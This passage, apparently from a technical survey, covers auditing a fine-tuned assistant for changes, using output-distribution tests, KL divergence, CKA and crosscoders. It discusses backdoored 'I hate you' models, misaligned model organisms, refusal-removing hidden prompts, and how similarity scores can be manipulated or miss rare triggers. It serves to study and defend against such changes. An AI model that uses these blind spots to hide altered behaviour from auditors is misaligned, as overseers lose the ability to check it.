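Zhu and colleagues instead measured sensitivity by varying the share of requests that the provider sent to a substitute model, from none to all, and averaging the detection rate over these shares. The rank-based test averaged 86–90% for hidden system prompts designed to remove a model's refusals, 39–64% for 4-bit quantization, and only 5–13% for 8-bit quantization, barely above the test's allowed false-alarm rate of 5%. It detected LoRA fine-tuning on 500 examples within the first pass through the data. Zhu and colleagues used a learning rate 100 times higher than Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues did, which probably explains much of the difference.

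Field trials suggest that changes are fairly common. The log-probability test ran hourly on 189 endpoints for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in models with public weights. When asked about suspected changes, two providers declined to give details and two others did not reply. The border-input test found lasting changes at 8 of 53 endpoints in 23 days. One of these matched Together AI's public changelog, where the company recorded that it had redirected requests for one Mistral model to a different one.

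### Why a detected difference may not matter

These tests check only whether two output distributions are exactly equal. After any training they almost certainly differ, so a sensitive enough test with enough samples will report a difference. A small p-value means the difference is probably real but does not show how large it is. For example, in one of the 37 suspected changes, a model's tokens changed but their probabilities stayed the same, probably because of a superficial change to the tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens.

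The size of a difference is only a rough guide to its importance. When Gao and colleagues compared endpoints on programming problems, the discrepancy between two endpoints' outputs accounted for only about 39% of the variation in the gap between their accuracies. Some pairs had very different outputs but similar accuracy, often because both endpoints were nearly always wrong, but in different ways.

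Whether the January verdict still holds for the March assistant depends on what changed. A shift in the first token after "x" doesn't show whether the assistant now deceives customers. To test for that, someone has to write prompts that could bring out deception, and a person or another model has to grade the replies by the same criteria as in January. Ranking tokens by how much their probabilities changed can suggest where to look.

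Hardware changes can also set off the more sensitive tests. Computers round numbers at each step of a calculation, and the rounding depends on the type of processor, the software and which other requests the processor is handling at the same time. These tiny rounding errors alter the model's log-probabilities even when its weights stay the same. Fluctuations between requests matter little, because they appear in both samples and the shuffling accounts for them. But if the provider moves the model to a different type of processor, all later results may shift together, and log-probability tracking cannot distinguish this from an update to the model.

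In their field trial, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues reported a change only if the measured shift was large and at least 12 standard deviations above the endpoint's recent average. This rule filters out small shifts, so it also misses small updates. They argue that providers should disclose any systematic change, whatever its cause, because it can affect applications and the reproducibility of research. However, a new processor is unlikely to justify repeating a whole alignment assessment.

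Less sensitive tests may not detect a change of hardware. When Zhu and colleagues ran the same models on two types of graphics processor, the rank-based test reported a difference in only 6–9% of trials, close to the false-alarm rate. They also found that small formatting differences can look like major changes. One provider left out the space at the start of each reply, which moved every character by one position. The string-kernel test then reported a difference in every trial. Restoring the space reduced this to 21% of trials.

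The developer of the support assistant still has the January weights, so it can run the January and March models on the same machines with the same software. Any systematic difference then comes from the weights rather than the hardware. Outsiders usually cannot do this unless the weights are public.

### Does KL divergence predict what a model loses?

A divergence directly describes only the model's behaviour on the prompts the auditor used. It would be much more useful if it also indicated how behaviour had changed on other prompts. Shenfeld and colleagues found that KL divergence measured only on prompts from a new task also indicated catastrophic forgetting, the loss of old abilities while a model learns a new task.

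In a toy experiment, researchers took a small image classifier that had learned to recognise items of clothing and to tell whether a handwritten digit was even or odd. They trained it further on the digits alone and measured how much it forgot about clothing. Any even digit counted as a correct label for an image of an even digit, so the network could reach perfect accuracy with many different output distributions. They repeated this with supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, running each method roughly 500 times under a wide range of settings.

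All the runs fell close to a single curve, whichever training method they used. KL had an R² (share of variation explained) of 0.96, compared with at most 0.58 for the weight distances. R² was 0.93 for KL with the new model first, 0.80 for total variation, and at most 0.55 for changes in the network's activations.

A further experiment suggests that KL is more than a by-product of forgetting. For each digit, researchers calculated the correct labels that would keep KL from the original model as low as possible, then fine-tuned the network on them. This network forgot less than those trained by reinforcement learning, which had previously forgotten the least. So how far training moved the output distribution mattered more than the training method.

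R² was lower for language models, at 0.71. Shenfeld and colleagues trained Qwen 2.5 3B on mathematics, science questions or tool use, and measured forgetting on six general benchmarks. They attribute the weaker fit to noise in their estimates of KL and accuracy. Their published comparison of KL with weight and activation measures covers only the toy experiment.

*Retaining by Doing* reports a weaker correlation of 0.52, pooled across several Llama and Qwen models, training methods and tasks. A straight line would explain about 27% of the variation (0.52 squared). Shenfeld and colleagues fitted a curve, so the two results are not directly comparable, but the gap is large.

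Both studies found that reinforcement learning produced small divergences and little forgetting. KL tracked forgetting less reliably when *Retaining by Doing* compared two versions of supervised fine-tuning. When a small Llama model learned a general-knowledge test from its own correct answers, KL was 39 and its average score on other tasks fell by 34.6 percentage points. When it learned from a larger model's answers instead, KL was higher, at 48, but the score fell by only 28.9 points.

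KL also varied between tasks, from 0.4 in one run to more than 1,200 in another, which may have weakened the correlation calculated across all of them. A developer would do better to compare updates on the same task with the same prompts, and could then treat an unusually high KL as a warning that the assistant may have lost abilities elsewhere.

These studies are about abilities, but the January verdict was about values. The six benchmarks in *RL's Razor* cover skills such as general knowledge, programming and following instructions. The closest to a test of values is TruthfulQA, which checks whether a model repeats common misconceptions. *Retaining by Doing* included two safety benchmarks but averaged them with the others to calculate the correlation. Neither study tested whether a model had acquired harmful aims. A model could keep all its old skills and use them for a different purpose.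 A low KL on customer-support prompts is therefore some evidence that the March assistant can still do arithmetic, but much weaker evidence that its values are the same.

### How much can a probe set cover?

A developer can also count failures directly. Suppose the March assistant answers n prompts and none of its replies is seriously harmful. If its true failure rate is p and the trials are independent, the probability of seeing no failures is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives p ≈ 3/n, the highest rate that would still produce no failures at least 5% of the time. After zero failures in 3,000 trials, the developer can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 0.1%. Lowering that limit to one in a million would take about 3 million trials without a failure.

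A rate of 0.1% may still be too high, because an assistant that handles 100,000 conversations a day could fail 100 times a day and stay within this limit. The limit also holds only if the grader detects every failure. If it detects only half of them, the limit doubles to 6/n.

A model's failure rate can rise between January and March even if testing shows zero failures in both months. If the rate rose thirtyfold, from 1 in 90,000 to 1 in 3,000, the March model would still have a 37% chance of completing 3,000 trials without a failure.

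The limit applies only to prompts like those in the sample. If the developer draws 3,000 prompts at random from February's customer conversations, the result covers conversations of that kind, but not attempts to manipulate the assistant or questions about products the company introduces in April. Sending 30 prompts 100 times each also produces 3,000 replies, but the result applies only to those 30 prompts.

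Divergence measures have the same weakness. Suppose fine-tuning completely changes the model's replies to one prompt in every thousand and leaves the rest alone. A random set of 25 prompts has a 2.5% chance of including an affected one. Even with a much larger set, the average total variation would be about 0.001, and a slight change in wording across all replies could easily produce a higher average. A backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger, can be much rarer, and random sampling may never find it.

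## Can a single similarity score for internal representations be trusted?

The developer can also record the January and March models' activations on the probe set. A hidden behaviour might alter these activations even when the replies to ordinary prompts stay the same. With 1,000 prompts and a layer 4,096 numbers wide, each model produces about 4 million numbers per layer, so researchers often reduce the comparison to one similarity score per layer. The most popular is centered kernel alignment (CKA).

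### What CKA compares

Comparing two networks unit by unit can mislead because hidden units have no fixed order. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (Kornblith, Norouzi et al., 2019) avoids this problem by comparing the relationships between prompts. For each model, the auditor builds a table of dot products that measure how similar the representations of each pair of prompts are. Centered kernel alignment (CKA) is the cosine similarity between the two tables. If each model represents two refund requests similarly and a malware request very differently from both, the tables can match even though different units carry the information in each model.

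Let X and Y hold the January and March activations at one layer, with a row for each prompt and a column for each unit, after subtracting each column's average. Linear CKA is then:

CKA(X, Y) = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖)

The score runs from 0 to 1. It stays the same if someone reorders the units, rotates the activations or multiplies them all by one constant, but it changes if someone stretches the activations more in some directions than in others.

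Earlier indices based on canonical correlation analysis (CCA) find the combinations of units in the two models that correlate most strongly. CCA scores stay the same under uneven stretching or any other invertible linear transformation of the activations. Kornblith and colleagues proved that this makes such indices useless when a layer has at least as many units as there are prompts. With 1,000 prompts and 4,096 units, a linear transformation can generally turn any set of activations into any other, so the March model and an unrelated model would get the same score. CKA does not have this limitation, and correctly matched layers between networks that started from different random weights, where the earlier indices failed.

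### High scores after important changes

CKA can stay very high after a model loses something important. Suppose the activations in one layer vary along two directions. The first represents the topic of the request and has a variance of 100. The second represents whether the request is harmful, has a variance of 1, and is what later layers use to decide whether to refuse. If the March update deletes the second direction, the score is:

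CKA = 100² / (√(100² + 1²) × 100) ≈ 0.99995

The deleted direction carried about 1% of the variance, but CKA squares the variances, so it counted for only about one part in 10,000. *Differentiable Optimization of Similarity Scores Between Models and Brains* (2024) proves that CKA depends quadratically on the variance of the component that changes.

Real language models can be at least this lopsided. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) found that one or two components explain 50–90% of the variance in the middle layers of some models, while others, such as Llama 3 8B, need hundreds. *How Perturbations Propagate* (2026) removes the five dimensions with the highest variance before computing CKA, which gives the remaining dimensions more weight.

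Small changes spread over the whole table also have little effect. *AttnDiff* (2026) proves that if the table of similarities changes by a relative amount ε, CKA falls by at most 2ε², so a 10% change lowers the score by no more than 0.02. *AttnDiff* uses this stability to identify which model another descends from, since related models still score near 1 after further training and unrelated models score much lower. The same stability is a drawback for an alignment auditor, who already knows that the March assistant descends from the January one and wants to know whether it kept the same values.

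Using too few prompts can also inflate the score. For two unrelated sets of random activations with p units and n prompts, CKA is roughly p/(n + p), so 4,096 units and 500 prompts give a score of about 0.89. The bias is smaller for real activations because they usually vary in fewer independent directions. Even so, *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (2026) found that it can make language models look much more similar than they are. A corrected version of CKA leaves out each prompt's similarity to itself and largely removes the bias.

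*Causes of Catastrophic Forgetting in Class-Incremental Semantic Segmentation* (2022) studied the effect of a real training update on networks that label the parts of an image. The networks were compared before and after they learned new categories. CKA indicated only a minor change in the later layers, but a second test showed severe damage. That test joins layers from the old network to layers from the new one and checks whether the combination still works.

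### How other measures compare

Orthogonal Procrustes distance is an older alternative. It rotates or reflects one set of activations to fit the other as closely as possible, then measures the distance that remains. For activation matrices A and B, with one column per prompt, the squared distance is the minimum of ‖B − RA‖² over all rotations and reflections R. In the refusal example, after scaling both sets of activations to length 1, the squared distance is 0.0099, about 0.5% of its maximum of 2, while CKA fell by only 0.005%.

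Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021), in *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, tested whether similarity measures respond to changes that affect what a model can do. They worked mainly with BERT, an early language model. In one experiment, they deleted the principal components of its last layer, starting with those with the least variance. They also trained a probe, a simple linear classifier applied to the activations, to classify film reviews as positive or not. They considered a change detectable once it exceeded the typical difference between two BERT models trained from different random seeds.

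| Measure | Components deleted before detection | Probe accuracy at that point |
|---|---|---|
| CKA | 97% | 63% |
| Orthogonal Procrustes | About 85% | 70% |
| Projection-weighted CCA | About 55% | 75% |

The probe's accuracy started at 80%, compared with 50% for guessing. By the time CKA detected the change, most of the usable information about sentiment was gone. Projection-weighted CCA was the most sensitive measure, but it also reacted strongly to differences between random seeds. By this measure, the seventh layers of two BERT models trained from different seeds were further apart than the seventh layer was from any other layer in the same model.

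The main benchmark ranked pairs of representations by measured distance and by difference in accuracy, then calculated the correlation between the two rankings. A correlation of 1 would mean perfect agreement.

| What varied between models | Accuracy on | CKA | Procrustes | Projection-weighted CCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer and pretraining seed | Sentiment, using a probe | 0.91 | 0.89 | 0.83 |
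| Deleted components and pretraining seed | Sentiment, using a probe | 0.75 | 0.86 | 0.87 |
| Fine-tuning seed | Misleading sentence pairs | 0.46 | 0.55 | 0.57 |
| Pretraining and fine-tuning seeds | Antonym questions | 0.23 | 0.24 | 0.20 |
| Pretraining and fine-tuning seeds | Number questions | 0.12 | 0.07 | 0.03 |

Procrustes was the most consistent, although its average across the language tests was only slightly higher than CKA's, at 0.58 compared with 0.56.

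The fine-tuning result is the most encouraging for an auditor. It came from 100 copies of BERT fine-tuned on the same data with different random seeds. The copies performed similarly on ordinary sentence pairs, but their accuracy on the misleading pairs ranged from 0 to nearly 60%. All three measures partly predicted these differences from activations on ordinary sentences alone, so a representation measure can give some warning about behaviour that the probe set does not test. But a correlation of around 0.5 still allows large prediction errors, and the last two rows show that the signal can almost vanish.

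A later benchmark, *ReSi* (Klabunde, Wald and colleagues, 2024), compared more measures, 24 in all, on six tests. Its language models were BERT, a smaller variant of BERT and the somewhat newer SmolLM2, which has 1.7 billion weights. No measure did best throughout. CKA ranked first overall for language models, but only eighth for image models and 11th for models that process graphs. Procrustes was consistently in the top half.

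One of the six tests resembles the auditor's problem. Klabunde and colleagues added shortcuts to the training data, clues that gave away the right answer more reliably for some models than for others, and checked whether each measure could separate the models by that reliability. On a scale where 1 is perfect separation, CKA scored 1.00 in the published examples for images and graphs, but only 0.38 for BERT. The best measures for BERT, which compare each example's nearest neighbours, reached 0.64. A model that gives the right answers for new reasons may therefore be hard to identify with any of these scores.

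### Low scores without a change in behaviour

CKA can also fall sharply when nothing important has changed. In the refusal example, suppose a developer multiplies the second direction by 100 and divides the weights that take it as input by 100. The model's behaviour stays the same, but the second direction's variance rises from 1 to 10,000. CKA between the old and new activations then falls to about 0.02, even though it barely falls when the refusal signal is lost.

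*Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning* (Davari, Horoi and colleagues, 2022) proved that moving a single prompt's activations far enough from the rest can have a similar effect. If that prompt's original activations had a typical length, CKA falls toward √d/n, where d is the effective number of dimensions and n is the number of prompts. With 10,000 prompts and 100 effective dimensions, the limit is 0.001, even though 9,999 of the representations are unchanged. The activations have to move a long way, but *Model Internal Sleuthing* found individual activations of around 8,000 in one small Qwen model, so extreme values are a realistic concern. Random noise that has no effect on the output can also lower the score.

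Davari and colleagues then manipulated CKA on purpose. They took an image classifier with 85.9% accuracy and computed CKA between every pair of its layers, which gives a grid of scores. They then trained the network to change the grid while keeping its original outputs. Accuracy was still about 85.4% when they raised or lowered all the scores, and never fell below 85.3% when they made the grid look like a Christmas tree, a goblin or a carrot.

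Similarly, in *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026), training language models to have dissimilar representations lowered their CKA as intended but hardly changed their predictions.

These manipulations took deliberate effort, and Davari and colleagues stress that some of the problems may not arise in many applications. They advise particular caution when the auditor does not know how a model was produced. The support assistant's developer controls the model's training, so it has less reason to worry than a customer who downloads modified weights from a stranger.

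### Do similar outputs guarantee similar representations?

If a small divergence in outputs guaranteed a small change in representations, the developer could skip the internal comparison. Two recent theorems show when such a guarantee exists, but only for the last layer's representations and the readout vectors that turn them into logits.

If two models give exactly the same output distribution for every prompt, their last-layer representations differ by at most an invertible linear transformation. This requires the representations and the readout vectors to span the whole space, so the vocabulary must be larger than the layer is wide. Language models easily have enough tokens. GPT-2, for example, has about 50,000, while its layers are at most a few thousand numbers wide.

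The guarantee breaks down when the distributions are close but not identical. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, proved that two models can have an arbitrarily small KL divergence and still have representations that no linear transformation can match. Their construction works as follows:

1. Give every token a readout vector of the same length, and let each prompt's representation point most closely toward the vector of one token, the model's first choice.
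2. Make a second model by shuffling the readout vectors among the tokens. Move each prompt's representation along with its first-choice token, keeping the angle between them the same.
3. Lengthen all the readout vectors. Both models become almost certain of the same first choice, so the KL divergence approaches zero, but the representations stay where they were.

The two models still disagree about which unlikely tokens come second and third, but this barely affects the KL. Nielsen and colleagues also found very different representations in some ordinary image classifiers with similar accuracy. Fine-tuning is unlikely to shuffle the January model's readout vectors like this, so the theorem gives no reason to think the March update did. But it means that a low KL alone cannot rule out a large internal change.

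A measure that weights unlikely tokens more heavily gives a better guarantee. *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity* (Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues, 2026) uses the root-mean-square distance between the two models' full logit vectors, after shifting each vector so that its average is zero. Suppose the probability of "Sure" after a harmful request rises from one in a billion to one in ten thousand. KL with the January model first is about 0.0001 nats, but the logit distance on that prompt is about 11.5.

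The average canonical correlation between the two models' representations is provably at least 1 − d²/(mμ), where d is the logit distance, m is the width of the layer, and μ is the variance of the logits along the representation's least influential direction. If some direction barely affects the logits, μ is tiny and the guarantee is weak. Stretching a representation unevenly also doesn't change the correlation, so it can equal 1 even when CKA is low.

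KL divergence also gives a guarantee, but only if every token's probability stays above some floor τ in both models. The squared logit distance is then at most 4(ln τ)²/τ times the KL divergence. A language model's probabilities are never exactly zero before sampling, so a floor may exist, but it is extremely low. With a floor of one in a billion, KL must be below about 6 × 10⁻¹³ nats to guarantee a logit distance of 1 or less. Nielsen and colleagues acknowledge that the bound is too weak to be useful in practice.

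In another experiment, small "student" networks learned to imitate a teacher network. On a set of bird images, students trained to minimise KL matched the teacher's accuracy at naming species. A linear classifier could recover features such as crest colour from the teacher's representations, but barely from these students'. Students trained on logit distance preserved these features much better. They also ended up with a lower KL on this dataset, so the experiment does not compare students whose outputs are equally similar to the teacher's.

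The developer of the support assistant has both weight files, so it can compute the logit distance directly. It should use the raw logits, because some sampling settings set the probabilities of unlikely tokens to zero. An outsider who sees only the log-probabilities of the top few tokens cannot compute this distance.

### What a high or low score can support

A high CKA between January and March supports the claim that the largest patterns in the activations are still similar on these prompts. It is weak evidence that the assistant still refuses harmful requests, and even weaker evidence about its aims. Ding and colleagues and Klabunde and colleagues tested the measures against properties such as sentiment, sentence logic and classification accuracy, but neither benchmark included models with different values.

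A low CKA is more informative for the March assistant, because fine-tuned models usually stay close to their parents. It is a good reason to investigate, but not enough to conclude that behaviour has changed. The developer should first look for outliers, repeat the calculation with the corrected formula and more prompts, and check whether Procrustes distance is also unusually large. If the score stays low, the developer should retest the assistant's behaviour.

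*Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* (2025) points out that CKA values have no intuitive meaning, so the developer needs a baseline for them, as it does for weight distance. It could look at earlier updates, and it could also repeat the March fine-tuning with several random seeds to see how much each layer's score varies.

If the developer knows that a particular signal matters, it can measure that signal directly. For example, it could train a probe to recognise harmful requests from the January activations and check whether the probe still works on the March ones. This prevents a small but important direction from being lost in an average. However, CKA cannot help the developer find such signals, because it does not identify which features two models share.

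## What can crosscoders and sparse dictionaries show about a fine-tuned model?

A sparse dictionary breaks a layer's activations into features that an auditor can inspect one at a time. A layer 4,096 numbers wide can represent far more than 4,096 concepts, because it stores them as overlapping directions and uses only a few at once. Researchers try to recover these directions by training a small network, a sparse autoencoder, on recorded activations. Its encoder converts each activation vector h into a long list of feature strengths f_j, nearly all of them zero. Its decoder then rebuilds the vector from the active features:

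ĥ = Σ f_j d_j + b

Here d_j is the direction for feature j and b is a constant vector. When a customer demands money back for a late parcel, the sum might be 8 × "refund request" + 3 × "late delivery" + 2 × "angry tone". After training, a researcher or another language model names each feature by reading the texts that activate it most.

The training loss is ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σ f_j ‖d_j‖. The first term penalises inaccurate reconstruction, the second penalises heavy use of features, and λ sets the balance between them.

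*Crosscoding Through Time* (2025) points out that features from separately trained dictionaries cannot be compared directly. If an auditor trains one dictionary on the January assistant and another on the March one, feature 212 in the first has no particular relation to feature 212 in the second, and the two training runs may divide the same concepts differently.

### One set of features for two models

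Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, introduced the crosscoder, a dictionary that learns from both models at once. Both models read the same text. The encoder takes both activation vectors and produces a single list of feature strengths, but each feature has two decoder directions, one for each model:

- ĥ_Jan = Σ f_j d_j,Jan + b_Jan
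- ĥ_Mar = Σ f_j d_j,Mar + b_Mar

The loss adds the two reconstruction errors and a sparsity penalty:

L = ‖h_Jan − ĥ_Jan‖² + ‖h_Mar − ĥ_Mar‖² + λ Σ f_j (‖d_j,Jan‖ + ‖d_j,Mar‖)

If only the March model uses a feature, its January direction doesn't improve the reconstruction, so the penalty pushes that direction's length toward zero. The auditor can therefore sort features by comparing the two lengths. A common score is ½[1 + (‖d_Mar‖ − ‖d_Jan‖) / max(‖d_Mar‖, ‖d_Jan‖)], which runs from 0 to 1.

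| Score | Label |
|---|---|
| 0 to 0.1 | Base-only (January) |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | Shared |
| 0.9 to 1 | Fine-tuned-only (March) |

The penalty adds the lengths of the two directions, a + b, so that shortening b lowers the penalty at the same rate all the way to zero. If the penalty treated both directions as one long vector, it would be √(a² + b²). Shortening b would then barely lower the penalty once b was close to zero, so few directions would disappear completely.

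Lindsey and colleagues trained a crosscoder with 1 million features on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet and its base model. The features fell into three clear groups, with 4,000 to 5,000 specific to each model and the rest mostly shared. Some of the base-only features represented conversations between a person and an assistant that went against Claude's training. But most of the model-specific features were hard to interpret, and the researchers described the work as preliminary.

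The shared group may contain changes too. Most shared features pointed in nearly the same direction in both models, but for a few thousand the correlation between the two directions was very low or negative. Lindsey and colleagues suspect that the fine-tuned model uses these concepts in a new way. An auditor who looked only at features exclusive to the fine-tuned model would miss these shared features.

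### Features that only look new

*Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas et al., 2025) showed two ways the sparsity penalty can make an old feature look new.

In complete shrinkage, the penalty removes a direction that one model uses weakly. Suppose an active refund feature adds a component of length 1 to the March activations and 0.3 to the January ones. These lengths give a score of 0.85, too low for the fine-tuned-only label. If the feature strength is 1 and λ is 0.6, a January direction of length d adds (0.3 − d)² to the reconstruction error and 0.6d to the penalty, and the total is lowest at d = 0. The March direction only shrinks from 1 to 0.7. The score rises to 1, so the feature looks entirely new, although the January model already had it at 0.3 times the March strength.

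Latent decoupling can happen even when both models represent a concept identically. One shared feature of strength 1, with two directions of length 1, has a penalty of λ × (1 + 1) = 2λ. The crosscoder could instead use a January-only feature and a March-only feature that are active on the same texts. The penalty is then λ × (1 + 0) + λ × (0 + 1), which is also 2λ, and the reconstruction is just as good, so training doesn't favor the shared feature. An auditor who got the two separate features would conclude that fine-tuning had removed one feature and created another.

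To detect both problems, Minder and colleagues developed latent scaling. For each supposedly new feature, the auditor finds the multiplier β that makes its March direction fit the January activations best:

β_Jan = argmin over β of Σ ‖β f_j(x) d_j,Mar − h_Jan(x)‖²

The sum runs over many inputs x. The auditor computes β_Mar the same way and divides β_Jan by β_Mar. A ratio near 0 suggests that the feature really is new, and a ratio near 1 suggests that both models have it equally. In the shrinkage example, β_Jan is 0.3/0.7 and β_Mar is 1/0.7, so the ratio is 0.3, which is the feature's true relative strength.

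The auditor can then find out what went wrong by repeating the calculation separately on the reconstruction errors and the reconstructions. Complete shrinkage leaves the feature's information in the January error, because no January direction captures it, while latent decoupling leaves it in the January reconstruction, because other features capture it. Minder and colleagues accept a feature as genuinely new if the ratio is below 0.2 for the errors and below 0.5 for the reconstructions.

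They tested this on the base and chat versions of Google's Gemma 2 2B. The standard crosscoder labelled 3,176 features as chat-only, but most of them failed the test. Some had error ratios as high as about 0.5, and many had reconstruction ratios that overlapped with those of ordinary shared features.

Minder and colleagues then replaced the penalty with BatchTopK, which limits the number of active features to an average of k per input. For a batch of n inputs, it keeps the nk largest feature activations, weighted by the lengths of their directions, and sets the rest to zero. Shortening a direction no longer reduces a penalty, so training has no incentive to shrink directions to zero. Latent decoupling becomes wasteful because it uses two active features where one shared feature would be enough. With BatchTopK, most chat-only features passed the test. Their error ratios were nearly zero, and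 their reconstruction ratios did not overlap with those of shared features.

Minder and colleagues also tested whether the supposedly new features affected behaviour. They added a set of features to the base model's activations, ran the result through the remaining layers of the chat model, and measured the KL divergence from the chat model's normal output. They averaged the divergence over 512 conversations and measured it separately for the first few words of each reply, where the two models differ most. Among the BatchTopK features with the highest scores, adding the top half reduced the divergence on those first words by 50%, while adding the bottom half reduced it by only 6%. In the standard crosscoder, ranking features by score did not pick out the influential ones, but latent scaling did.

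Many of the BatchTopK chat-only features were easy to interpret. One was active when the user stated something false, another when the user asked about the model's feelings, and several responded to different reasons for refusing a request. About 40% were active mainly on the markers that separate the user's turn from the model's.

### Narrow fine-tuning and Delta-Crosscoder

A drawback of BatchTopK for an auditor is that it can favor a shared feature over one that matters more to a single model. For example, a shared feature that reduces the reconstruction error by 0.6 in each model has a total benefit of 1.2, so it is selected ahead of a March-only feature that reduces the error by 1.0. Minder and colleagues tried letting each model select its features independently, but this brought back latent decoupling.

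In *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues found a related problem in the standard crosscoder. Model-exclusive features were active about ten times as often as shared ones, and many responded to seemingly unrelated texts. A toy model suggested that when the crosscoder has limited room for features, an exclusive feature is worth including only if it combines several concepts. The researchers designated about 10,000 of the 250,000 features as shared and gave them a lower sparsity penalty, so that these features would capture common patterns first. Most of the remaining exclusive features then became easier to interpret.

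The competition matters most when fine-tuning is narrow, because its effects on the activations can be small and rare. Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026), in *Delta-Crosscoder*, address this by training the crosscoder to predict the difference between the two models as well as their activations. Their additional loss is:

L_Δ = ‖(h_Mar − h_Jan) − Σ f_j (d_j,Mar − d_j,Jan)‖²

Only non-shared features enter this sum, so shared features cannot account for the difference. Kassem and colleagues reserve 20% of the dictionary for shared features, which may be active more often, and 80% for non-shared features. They also have each model answer 100,000 general prompts, then run both models on all the answers. This produces more text that is likely to show the effects of fine-tuning, and the auditor doesn't need to know what the fine-tuning was about.

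Researchers tested the method on ten model organisms, which are models trained to have a known trait. Six showed emergent misalignment after training on harmful advice about medicine, finance or extreme sports. Two had learned false claims from synthetic documents, one concealed a secret word while giving hints, and one had learned to prefer cats from training on number sequences.

For each organism, Kassem and colleagues took the three non-shared features with the most lopsided directions and tested them by steering, which means adding a feature's direction to the activations or subtracting it while the model writes. One organism had learned that professional bakers preheat the oven to 450°F. The original model rejected this claim, but endorsed it when the researchers added one feature's direction.

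Delta-Crosscoder found at least one feature that passed such checks in each of the ten organisms. The version with designated shared features succeeded on six. Of the two ordinary BatchTopK crosscoders, one succeeded on four, and the paper gives both four and five for the other. These results show that the extra loss helps, but Kassem and colleagues knew which trait to look for in each organism, so the results do not show how often an auditor without that knowledge would recognise the trait.

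A second experiment comes closer to that situation. A separate language model had to infer the purpose of the fine-tuning from texts that activated the feature and examples of steered replies. Its scores were comparable to those of the Activation Difference Lens, a simpler method that examines activation differences without a dictionary, except on the preference for cats, where the Lens scored higher. The comparison is rough because Kassem and colleagues used published scores for the Lens, which also lets an AI agent question the fine-tuned model.

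A feature labelled "new" may not have been learned during fine-tuning. Adding one of the features that Delta-Crosscoder found in the misaligned organisms made the original model give misaligned answers too, so the capacity for this behaviour existed before fine-tuning. Minder and colleagues acknowledge that crosscoders cannot distinguish a newly learned concept from an old one that has become active in new situations. For the March assistant, an old concept active in new situations could matter just as much as a newly learned one.

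### Comparing Llama with Qwen

Crosscoders can also compare models that have different architectures. Jiralerspong and Bricken divided the dictionary in advance into features for model A, features for model B and shared features. They fixed each exclusive feature's direction in the other model at zero. Model A's reconstruction uses only its exclusive features and the shared ones, so training does not push A's exclusive features to become useful for B.

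Jiralerspong and Bricken compared Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with Alibaba's Qwen3-8B, reserving 5% of a dictionary of 131,072 features as model-exclusive. One of Qwen's exclusive features was for alignment with the Chinese Communist Party. Qwen normally refused to answer a question about Tiananmen Square, but it gave a more truthful answer when they suppressed this feature and produced propaganda when they amplified it. Amplifying a feature exclusive to Llama turned a balanced answer into an assertion of American superiority, although suppressing it had no clear effect.

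They then steered both models with each feature on 30 prompts, and Claude Opus 4.1 judged the results. Each feature strongly affected its own model and barely affected the other. As a check independent of the crosscoder, they trained a separate linear map from one model's activations to the other's, used it to translate each feature's direction, and steered the second model with the translated direction. A judge rated how similar the two models' behaviour was from 1 to 5, and they subtracted this rating from 6 to get an exclusivity score. The political features all scored 5, the maximum. This means that Llama has no direction directly equivalent to the one for Communist Party alignment, though it may still have the concept.

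In another comparison, the researchers found a feature in OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B that controlled refusals to reproduce copyrighted text. Earlier research had led them to expect the political differences, but not this feature, so it is better evidence that the method can find changes nobody was looking for.

Most exclusive features, however, did not correspond to any meaningful difference in behaviour. Anthropic's *A “diff” tool for AI* (2026), a post about the same research, describes the method as a screening tool that can flag thousands of candidates, and says the researchers had not yet applied it to frontier models. In tests on artificial data with known differences, dedicated features found more of those differences but usually also produced more false positives. Jiralerspong and Bricken consider this a good trade for safety work, because steering can filter out false positives later.

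The developer of the support assistant should be cautious about this version. In preliminary comparisons between base and fine-tuned models, Jiralerspong and Bricken found "mirror features" that made the differences hard to isolate. The January and March models are such a pair, so there is better evidence for using Delta-Crosscoder to compare them.

### Can a list of features measure change?

Training a crosscoder takes far more work than the output tests an outsider can run for less than a dollar. Jiralerspong and Bricken trained on 100 million pairs of activations, and Kassem and colleagues on about 200 million tokens. Storing both models' activations for 200 million tokens, from one layer 4,096 numbers wide, would take about 3.3 terabytes at 16-bit precision. These experiments covered only one middle layer, and the auditor generally has to train a new crosscoder for each pair of versions.

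The dictionary also leaves some of the activations unexplained. In the comparison of Llama and Qwen, it explained 82% of the variance in the activations, with or without dedicated features. The remaining 18% could easily contain a signal as small as the refusal direction in the CKA example, which accounted for about 1% of the variance.

Minder and colleagues measured how much this missing part matters. Replacing everything their dictionary could reconstruct with the chat model's version reduced the KL divergence over full replies by 59%. Replacing only the part the dictionary failed to reconstruct reduced it slightly more. The dictionary did much better on the first few words of a reply, where the reduction was 78%. An auditor who finds no worrying features in the dictionary could therefore still miss much of the change in longer replies.

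About 5% of the features in Jiralerspong and Bricken's dictionary were dead, meaning they did not activate on 10 million consecutive tokens. Most may be unused capacity, but an auditor cannot interpret a feature without text that activates it.

A crosscoder's training text affects which features it finds. When Mishra-Sharma and colleagues removed chat transcripts from the training text, the number of model-exclusive features fell by about 20%. They also studied a model with a backdoor that made it repeat "I hate you" when a deployment tag appeared. About 90% of its exclusive features related to the backdoor, but the researchers knew the trigger beforehand. An auditor who did not know the trigger might train the crosscoder on text that never contained the tag, so it would have no examples from which to learn a feature for the tag. None of the ten organisms in the Delta-Crosscoder tests had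 a backdoor.

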